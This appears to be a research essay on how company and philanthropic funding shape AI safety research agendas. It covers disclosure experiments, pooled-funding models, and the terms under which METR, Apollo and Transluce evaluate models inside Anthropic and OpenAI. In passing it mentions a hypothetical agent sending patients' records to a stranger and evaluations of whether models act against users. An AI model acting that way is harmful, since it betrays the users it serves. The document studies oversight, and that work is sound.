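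Critics think that money of this kind has made AI safety too uniform. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) summarizes the complaint. The field grew up with close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. Critics including Timnit Gebru argue that these ties produced ideological sameness and shut out outsiders. Others add that a focus on technology pushed aside AI's more complicated effects on society.

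One reply is that the field has since broadened, and Bo and colleagues point to newer work on governance and on the safety of whole systems. Another is that Coefficient Giving says it looks for important and neglected problems, so it would be right to leave a subject such as bias to others if they were already paying for it. Some evidence suggests that alignment was neglected. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in 2024, less than the UK's opening £15 million. (Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy is its main funder.)

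The $12 million is 7% of the $168 million that Coefficient Giving reports for 2024 under its broader heading of technical safety, security and training. Both figures can be right, but anyone who argues that this money dominates the field, or that it is tiny, should say which figure they mean.

As with company funding, the effect depends on what the researchers would have done without the money, such as taking jobs at AI companies or studying AI's effects on society. No one seems to have tracked applicants to find out, although those a funder narrowly rejected would make a good comparison group.

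Smaller funders may not add as much variety as their number suggests. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* includes one that began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism and another that started as an AI safety training organization. Philanthropic and industry money also overlap. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt took part. Schmidt's organization, Schmidt Sciences, backs both the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project. All three men may have believed that AI was dangerous and that a safety-minded company would help, in which case their investments and grants have the same cause. They are still less independent of the industry than a foundation without such investments would be.

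### What researchers told interviewers

Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. They mainly studied why the field does so little research on actual users, but industry came up in the interviews. Two interviewees, one of whom worked in industry, worried about the influence of commercially motivated companies on research. Three others doubted the rigor or neutrality of companies' research. A manager at a nonprofit said that companies have "business incentives" to make their models look extremely robust, and that people trust the companies because they employ the best scientists.

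Most barriers researchers reported had nothing to do with companies. On a scale from 0 to 4, lack of time scored 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and lack of participants 1.8. The survey had no question about industry influence, so it can't show how widely researchers share the interviewees' worries.

Researchers rated how much studies with people would help with several AI risks, compared with methods such as automated benchmarks. For serious, current risks, sociotechnical researchers (who study AI together with the people around it) rated studies with people about 0.74 points higher than the other methods. Technical researchers' preference was 0.32 points smaller. A host who invites mostly technical people will therefore tend to get an agenda of benchmarks, whoever pays for the meeting.

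Funding limits can have the same effect regardless of anyone's opinion. One interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000, while another had planned a study of people using AI that would have cost $300,000. The Challenge Fund's limit of £200,000 (about $268,000) would not have covered that study, but the Alignment Project's limit of £1 million would have. Bo and colleagues also argue that describing a funding program in technical terms discourages people from writing other kinds of proposals, citing the Alignment Project as an example.

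The researchers have a stake here because they all do studies with people. They also acknowledge that those who agreed to an interview probably already liked such studies, and that few industry researchers took part.

### Companies that hold the data as well as the money

In most fields, including climate science, a company that funds research can't stop others from gathering evidence. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that technology is different because its products record how people use them, and the companies own the records. They compare this to a world where only oil companies had data on how fossil fuels affect the climate, and had good legal reasons to keep it private.

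Their examples come mostly from social media. X told some researchers to delete the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. Researchers in a data-sharing program with Facebook waited almost two years for the data, and learned after publishing several papers that it left out nearly half of the users whose politics were known. For a large study of the 2020 US election, academics with existing ties to Meta led the work, and Meta had to approve every experiment. The study's outside observer called this "independence by permission."

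In a current project, four laboratories can study teenagers' use of Meta's platforms but not the specific posts they saw. Meta's own researchers had found that 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw was close to eating-disorder content, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. The outside laboratories can't check or build on this finding without the posts, so the data restriction keeps the question off their agenda without Meta having to rank research questions.

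The argument fits AI safety only partly. Outsiders can download many AI models and experiment on them without permission, which nobody can do with Facebook's feed. The UK institute also has priority access to leading models, so a government can provide access that a company might refuse. But the largest companies keep their best models, and the records of what people ask those models, on their own computers. That matters most for harms that develop through use, such as dependence on a chatbot. A grant of model access from OpenAI is generous, but OpenAI can decline to renew it.

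### How far the records show a tilt

The table shows which of each host's published items count as sellable. Evaluation, monitoring and auditing do, but limits on deployment, slower development, and research whose form is still undecided do not.

| Host | Items | Sellable | Not sellable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | 11 projects | 8 | 3 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 3 directions | 1 | 2 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 3 aims for model safety | 1 | 2 |
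| Alignment Project | 2 challenges | 0 | 2 |
| Singapore Consensus | 3 parts | 2 | 1 |

Of the 17 items from hosts with company ties, 10 are sellable, compared with two of five from government hosts. Without the AI Safety Fund, the first figure drops to two of six, and the difference disappears. The higher share among hosts with company ties therefore depends on one fund, which explicitly asked for evaluations, and on whether a benchmark counts as something to sell. The table omits Coefficient Giving, which spends more than all the others combined, because its 21 areas overlap too much to code.

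None of these lists includes limits on deployment or slower development. Companies have a plain commercial reason to leave them out. The British government wants people to adopt AI, and Singapore needed its guests to agree. Coefficient Giving would not normally fund work on such limits from its technical budget, although it could through its policy grants.

The rule also misses indirect gains, which may be the largest commercial interest in safety research. A free alignment method that made customers trust AI models more could be worth a great deal to the Alignment Project's company partners, and it would also protect everyone else. Companies with this motive can still fund excellent research, but the motive gives them no reason to fund work on whether to withhold a model.

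The best evidence of what funders left out is their own records of rejected applications. The Alignment Project rejected at least 740 and the AI Safety Fund about 90. A list of the rejected titles, without names, would show whether the funders passed over proposals for work on restraint or received hardly any.

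## Tests of safeguards against host influence

A published list of rejected proposals would be a form of disclosure, the safeguard that hosts and funders accept most readily. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest relies on it. Disclosure costs little and leaves the host in charge. Researchers have also tested it more carefully than any other safeguard, using randomized experiments. The evidence on the others, such as keeping sponsors away from the program, pooling their money or refusing it, is mostly a record of what happened after they were adopted.

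### Disclosing the conflict

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had people guess the value of the coins in a jar. The guessers saw each jar briefly from a distance, earned more for more accurate guesses, and received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar properly. Advisers who were paid more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16.50 on average. Advisers who were paid more when the guess was too high suggested about $20 if the guesser didn't know about this arrangement, and about $24 if the guesser did.

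Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough to cancel the exaggeration, so they earned less than guessers who didn't know. Cain and colleagues give two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict. The advisers feel morally licensed to push harder, and they expect the listener to discount the advice anyway. If the filter company opened its meeting by announcing that it sells filters, its staff might therefore argue for filters more strongly.

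Concern for their reputations might restrain advisers at a real meeting. In a similar experiment with coin jars, Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, gave advisers that concern and found that mandatory disclosure could still make the problem worse. Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps, but Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of these made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying on purpose. Vendors who sincerely believe in filters, like those Grigg describes, aren't lying. Disclosure can also lower trust in advice while increasing the pressure to follow it. A guest who has just heard the host admit its interest may feel that voting against filters would amount to accusing the host.

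Readers of a published result face less social pressure. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, sent 503 American internists short descriptions of trials of three invented drugs, and 269 replied. The researchers randomly varied each trial's rigor and whether the description mentioned company funding, NIH funding or neither. Doctors were less willing to prescribe a drug after a company-funded trial, with odds 0.52 times those for an NIH-funded trial. If half the doctors would have prescribed the drug after an NIH-funded trial, about a third would have after a company-funded one.

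The doctors marked down rigorous company-funded trials about as much as weak ones, Medical Xpress (2012) reported. Mentioning company funding, compared with mentioning no funding, counted against a trial about as much as a drop from medium to low rigor (odds ratios of 0.68 and 0.64). That might be reasonable if company trials have problems that a summary hides, such as unpublished unfavorable results. The doctors also knew that the trials were imaginary and that the experiment was about funding, which may have made them more suspicious than usual. For a research agenda, the danger is that readers who learn of the host's stake will discount all ten priorities equally, including the good ones.

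Peer reviewers have more time and more information than either group. *The impact of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomized trial at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* that covered 1,480 manuscripts and 838 reviewers from 2014 to 2018. Some reviewers saw the authors' full conflict statements and others did not. Each reviewer then estimated the score they would have given in the other group.

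| Average overall quality, from 1 to 5 | No disclosure | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| All manuscripts | 2.70 | 2.74 |
| Manuscripts whose authors had conflicts | 2.85 | 2.96 |

Neither difference was statistically significant, and scores were higher with disclosure in both cases. The reviewers told John and colleagues that conflicts mattered and that they could correct for them, but their estimates for the other group were almost identical to the scores they had given (2.67 against 2.69). UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don't Affect Peer Review* (2019) suggests that reviewers had no clear guidance on how to use the information.

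In 2026, RAND claimed of its agenda with Irregular that disclosure sharpens reviewers' scrutiny. This trial does not support that claim. But RAND also told its reviewers to look for features of the method that could favor the conflicted authors, and the journal's reviewers had no such instructions. The instructions may well have helped, though nobody has tested them. An easy test would be to give half of an agenda's reviewers the disclosure alone and the other half the disclosure and a list of things to check.

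Disclosure protects the fifth step, the report, by helping people interpret the finished text, but it comes too late to change the subject or the guest list. An AI security meeting could disclose its invitations and scores, which would be more useful than disclosing only that the host sells filters. Suppose the filter company invites 30 filter researchers and 30 others, and 28 of the filter researchers come but only 12 of the others. Then 70% of the guests work on filters, although the invitations were balanced. Anyone who saw only the guest list would blame the host's choices, while someone who also saw the invitations would know to ask why so many of the others stayed away. Scores broken down by employer would then show whether the filter researchers had changed the ranking.

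### Keeping the sponsor out of the program

ACCME's rules for doctors' courses, which it tightened in 2004, go further than disclosure by leaving the choice of content to the organizer. In principle this protects the first five steps, but, as Harrison argued, organizers can still hold more courses on subjects that attract company money.

Company spending on accredited courses kept growing for three years after the 2004 rules, then fell by about a third by 2010. The early growth probably means that the rules were weak or that companies were paying for something the rules didn't restrict, such as goodwill or more courses on the diseases their products treat. If companies had been paying mainly to control what speakers said, effective rules should have reduced spending immediately. The later fall is hard to credit to the rules because it coincided with a recession and a Senate inquiry into these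 grants.

The best sign that separation can work is still the Harvard course at Pri-Med.

At an AI security meeting, separation would mean that the company funds the event while other people write the starting list and choose the guests. People without a stake are hard to find, since academics have one too. One option is to start with people who bear the losses when security fails, such as a hospital's IT director, a bank's fraud team or an insurer. They may know little about prompt injection, but they can list the losses they want to avoid, and researchers can then turn those into projects. A list that began with "an agent sent our patients' records to a stranger" would allow for a filter, a limit on the agent's tools or a decision not to use an agent.

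This arrangement protects the second, third and fourth steps fairly well. Whether it protects the first depends on who approached whom. If the company offered to pay for "a meeting on detecting prompt injection", it had already chosen the subject before the independent committee existed.

### Pooled money

Pooling money from several sponsors weakens each one's influence over which questions are studied. The Health Effects Institute (HEI), a Boston nonprofit that studies how air pollution affects health, has worked this way since 1980. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor vehicle industry each supply about half of its core budget. HEI consults its sponsors on a plan every five years, but a committee of independent scientists chooses the studies. A separate committee that had no part in choosing the studies reviews the results and publishes its comments with the report.

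HEI's hardest test came in the late 1990s. Two large American studies had linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths, and the EPA relied on them to set a strict new standard. Industry groups attacked the findings and demanded the raw data, which the researchers had promised to keep confidential. HEI arranged for an outside team under Daniel Krewski, a statistician at the University of Ottawa, to reanalyze the data. In 2000 the team largely confirmed the original results, even though those results supported rules that would cost industry a great deal.

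An institute that served its industry sponsors would have had a strong reason to produce a vaguer answer than HEI did, though one unwelcome result doesn't prove that industry money never affected HEI's choices. The design helps because HEI's funders want different things. The agency writes pollution rules and the companies must obey them, so each can object if the program favors the other. Pooling money works against a commercial interest only when at least one funder doesn't share that interest. The AI Safety Fund also pools money, but its company backers have mostly the same interests, as the painkiller makers at IMMPACT did.

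Even HEI's committee can't decide that the most important question is how to reduce driving, because HEI's founding agreement limits it to studying what pollution does to health. Such an agreement can restrict an organization's research for decades.

A 2003 Italian law requires drug companies to pay the national drug agency, AIFA, 5% of what they spend on promotion. The companies have no say in how AIFA uses the money, part of which funds independent research. AIFA sets the topics, and researchers at public and nonprofit institutions compete for grants. The topics have included rare diseases and direct comparisons between treatments, which companies have little reason to fund.

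One of these trials, Short-HER, tested whether about 1,250 women with a type of breast cancer could take the drug trastuzumab for nine weeks instead of a year. A positive result could only have hurt the drug's maker. The results, published in 2018, did not establish that the short course was as good, although it caused fewer heart problems. This outcome did not hurt the manufacturer, but it gave doctors evidence on a question that a commercial sponsor would probably never have studied. Asking whether patients can use less of a drug is similar to asking whether to deploy an agent, because answering either question gives no one more to sell.

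The levy moved the power to choose trials from companies to the government. AIFA has not issued calls every year, and a government that wanted fewer awkward trials could issue fewer calls. An AI version could be a levy on vendors' spending on summits and marketing, with a committee to spend the money on meetings and follow-up research. At the Italian rate of 5%, a vendor that spent $2 million would owe $100,000. This would protect the sixth step best, and would also protect the first if the committee picked the subjects. It would probably need a law, because firms that stood to lose from independent questions would be the least likely to volunteer.

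### Turning the money down

Some organizers refuse company money. The University of Michigan's medical school decided in 2010 to stop taking it for doctors' courses. In 2021, after Timnit Gebru's departure from Google, three groups that run workshops at the main AI conferences (Black in AI, Queer in AI and Widening NLP) stopped accepting Google's money. FAccT turned down sponsorship from Google and Meta the next year, though it still needed other sponsors to cover its costs.

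Refusing sponsorship can prevent influence that rules on content miss. The Brazilian conference canceled its debate on childhood obesity because it feared losing sponsors, and no rule against interference would have prevented the cancellation. An organizer who has already given up the money can hold the debate without that fear. Refusal mainly protects the choice of subject, but it also limits some of the recruiting and follow-up work that sponsors use to shape a field.

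Researchers can boycott a company-hosted meeting, but their absence changes the vote. In the invented ballot among the filter company's forty guests, limits on agents' tools beat filters 24 to 16 in a head-to-head vote. The 24 included eleven people whose first choice was criteria for not deploying an agent. If those eleven had stayed away, filters would have won 16 to 13. A boycott helps only if it is large or public enough to discredit the meeting's list.

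### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge. These arrangements raise the same issues as industry-hosted meetings, because the company hosts outsiders, influences what they examine and has some control over what they publish.

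METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, was the first evaluator to begin under Anthropic's promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets conditions for the role, including that evaluators hold no equity in the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions within agreed categories, and it decides what belongs in them.

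OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research laboratory) and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models. OpenAI can ask them to delay publication as well as to redact. The terms that the evaluators have published differ in detail:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
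|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six staff, ongoing | Six staff for four months | Six weeks |
| What the company can redact | Sensitive information in set categories | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator can reveal about redactions | That they happened, and whether findings depended on them | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
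| Other limits | Anthropic judges what fits the categories | What staff say in conversation needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | No published results on internal-only models; OpenAI approves the staff |

METR's work for Anthropic has the longest record, and METR was able to criticize its host publicly. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the company's argument that its models posed very little risk of automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

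METR's larger study ran from August to October. METR held about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks and took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to the opening note of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the material could speed up other AI developers.

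METR could still publish an unwelcome conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, shows why access to the private report mattered. In its public August report, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than double, but the private version, which METR read, added that it might plausibly be more.

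The right to publish a verdict without the evidence helps a research field less than it helps a worried public, because other researchers can't check the reasoning, find errors or build a better measurement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young to have settled methods to audit against, and that standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment. Anthropic's worry about helping rivals is reasonable, but the redactions prevent outsiders from investigating some questions, as did Meta's refusal to release the posts that teenagers saw.

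*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) objects to METR as the evaluator as well as to the terms of its access. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. An accountant with such ties might have to give up an audit. METR's published disagreements are some evidence that friendship hasn't silenced it, but they don't show which subjects it chose not to pursue.

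The dispute at OpenAI is about scope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program but considers it well short of Altman's pledge, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the same complaint among safety researchers. OpenAI's plan for METR shows how a host can choose what evaluators examine while leaving them most other decisions. METR will set its own priorities, but only within one training run, OpenAI's largest of its kind so far. By December 4, Apollo Research was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, possibly so much that Apollo could not tell whether models would act against users or whether safeguards would catch them, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

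Apollo could make that complaint because it had negotiated the right to do so. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises a public account of what its staff asked to see, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected the conclusions. The full version will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These terms protect the report, which is the fifth step, and reveal the company's choices in the earlier steps, but the company still makes those choices.

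A security meeting could easily copy this. The host would agree in advance to publish every item proposed for the starting list, with a reason for each one it merged, reworded or removed. Guests would have the right to publish a dissent that the host couldn't edit. Readers would then at least know if someone had proposed "when not to deploy an agent" and the host had ruled it out of scope.

Funding could make such evaluators more independent. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments might support them, including how to fund them. A fund like HEI's, paid for equally by government and companies and with a separate committee choosing the questions, would give an evaluator another source of money if a company narrowed the scope of its work. The evaluator would still need a legal right of access, which HEI never needed because anyone can measure the air.

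### A second meeting under another host

A parallel meeting under a different host leaves the company's meeting unchanged and produces a second list to compare with the company's. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, found some support for this idea in later experiments. People still discounted biased advice too little after a disclosure, but one remedy was to show them biased and unbiased advice together and make the contrast explicit. A funder with both the filter company's list and a university's can see which items are missing from each, instead of having to imagine what another host would have produced.

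Both lists would be biased, since the university has interests too. Comparing them is most useful if the second host has different interests and works without seeing the first list. The comparison covers the first five steps at once, because the second host makes each choice again. The company could still fund only its own list afterwards.

Two lists will also differ by chance. Suppose the company's list has six filter items out of ten and the university's has three. If the hosts made no difference and the nine filter items were spread at random across the two lists, the company's would still have six or more about 18% of the time. If three pairs of meetings all split this way, a combined gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Six meetings cost far more than a disclosure statement, so funders might reserve them for agendas that will direct tens of millions of dollars.
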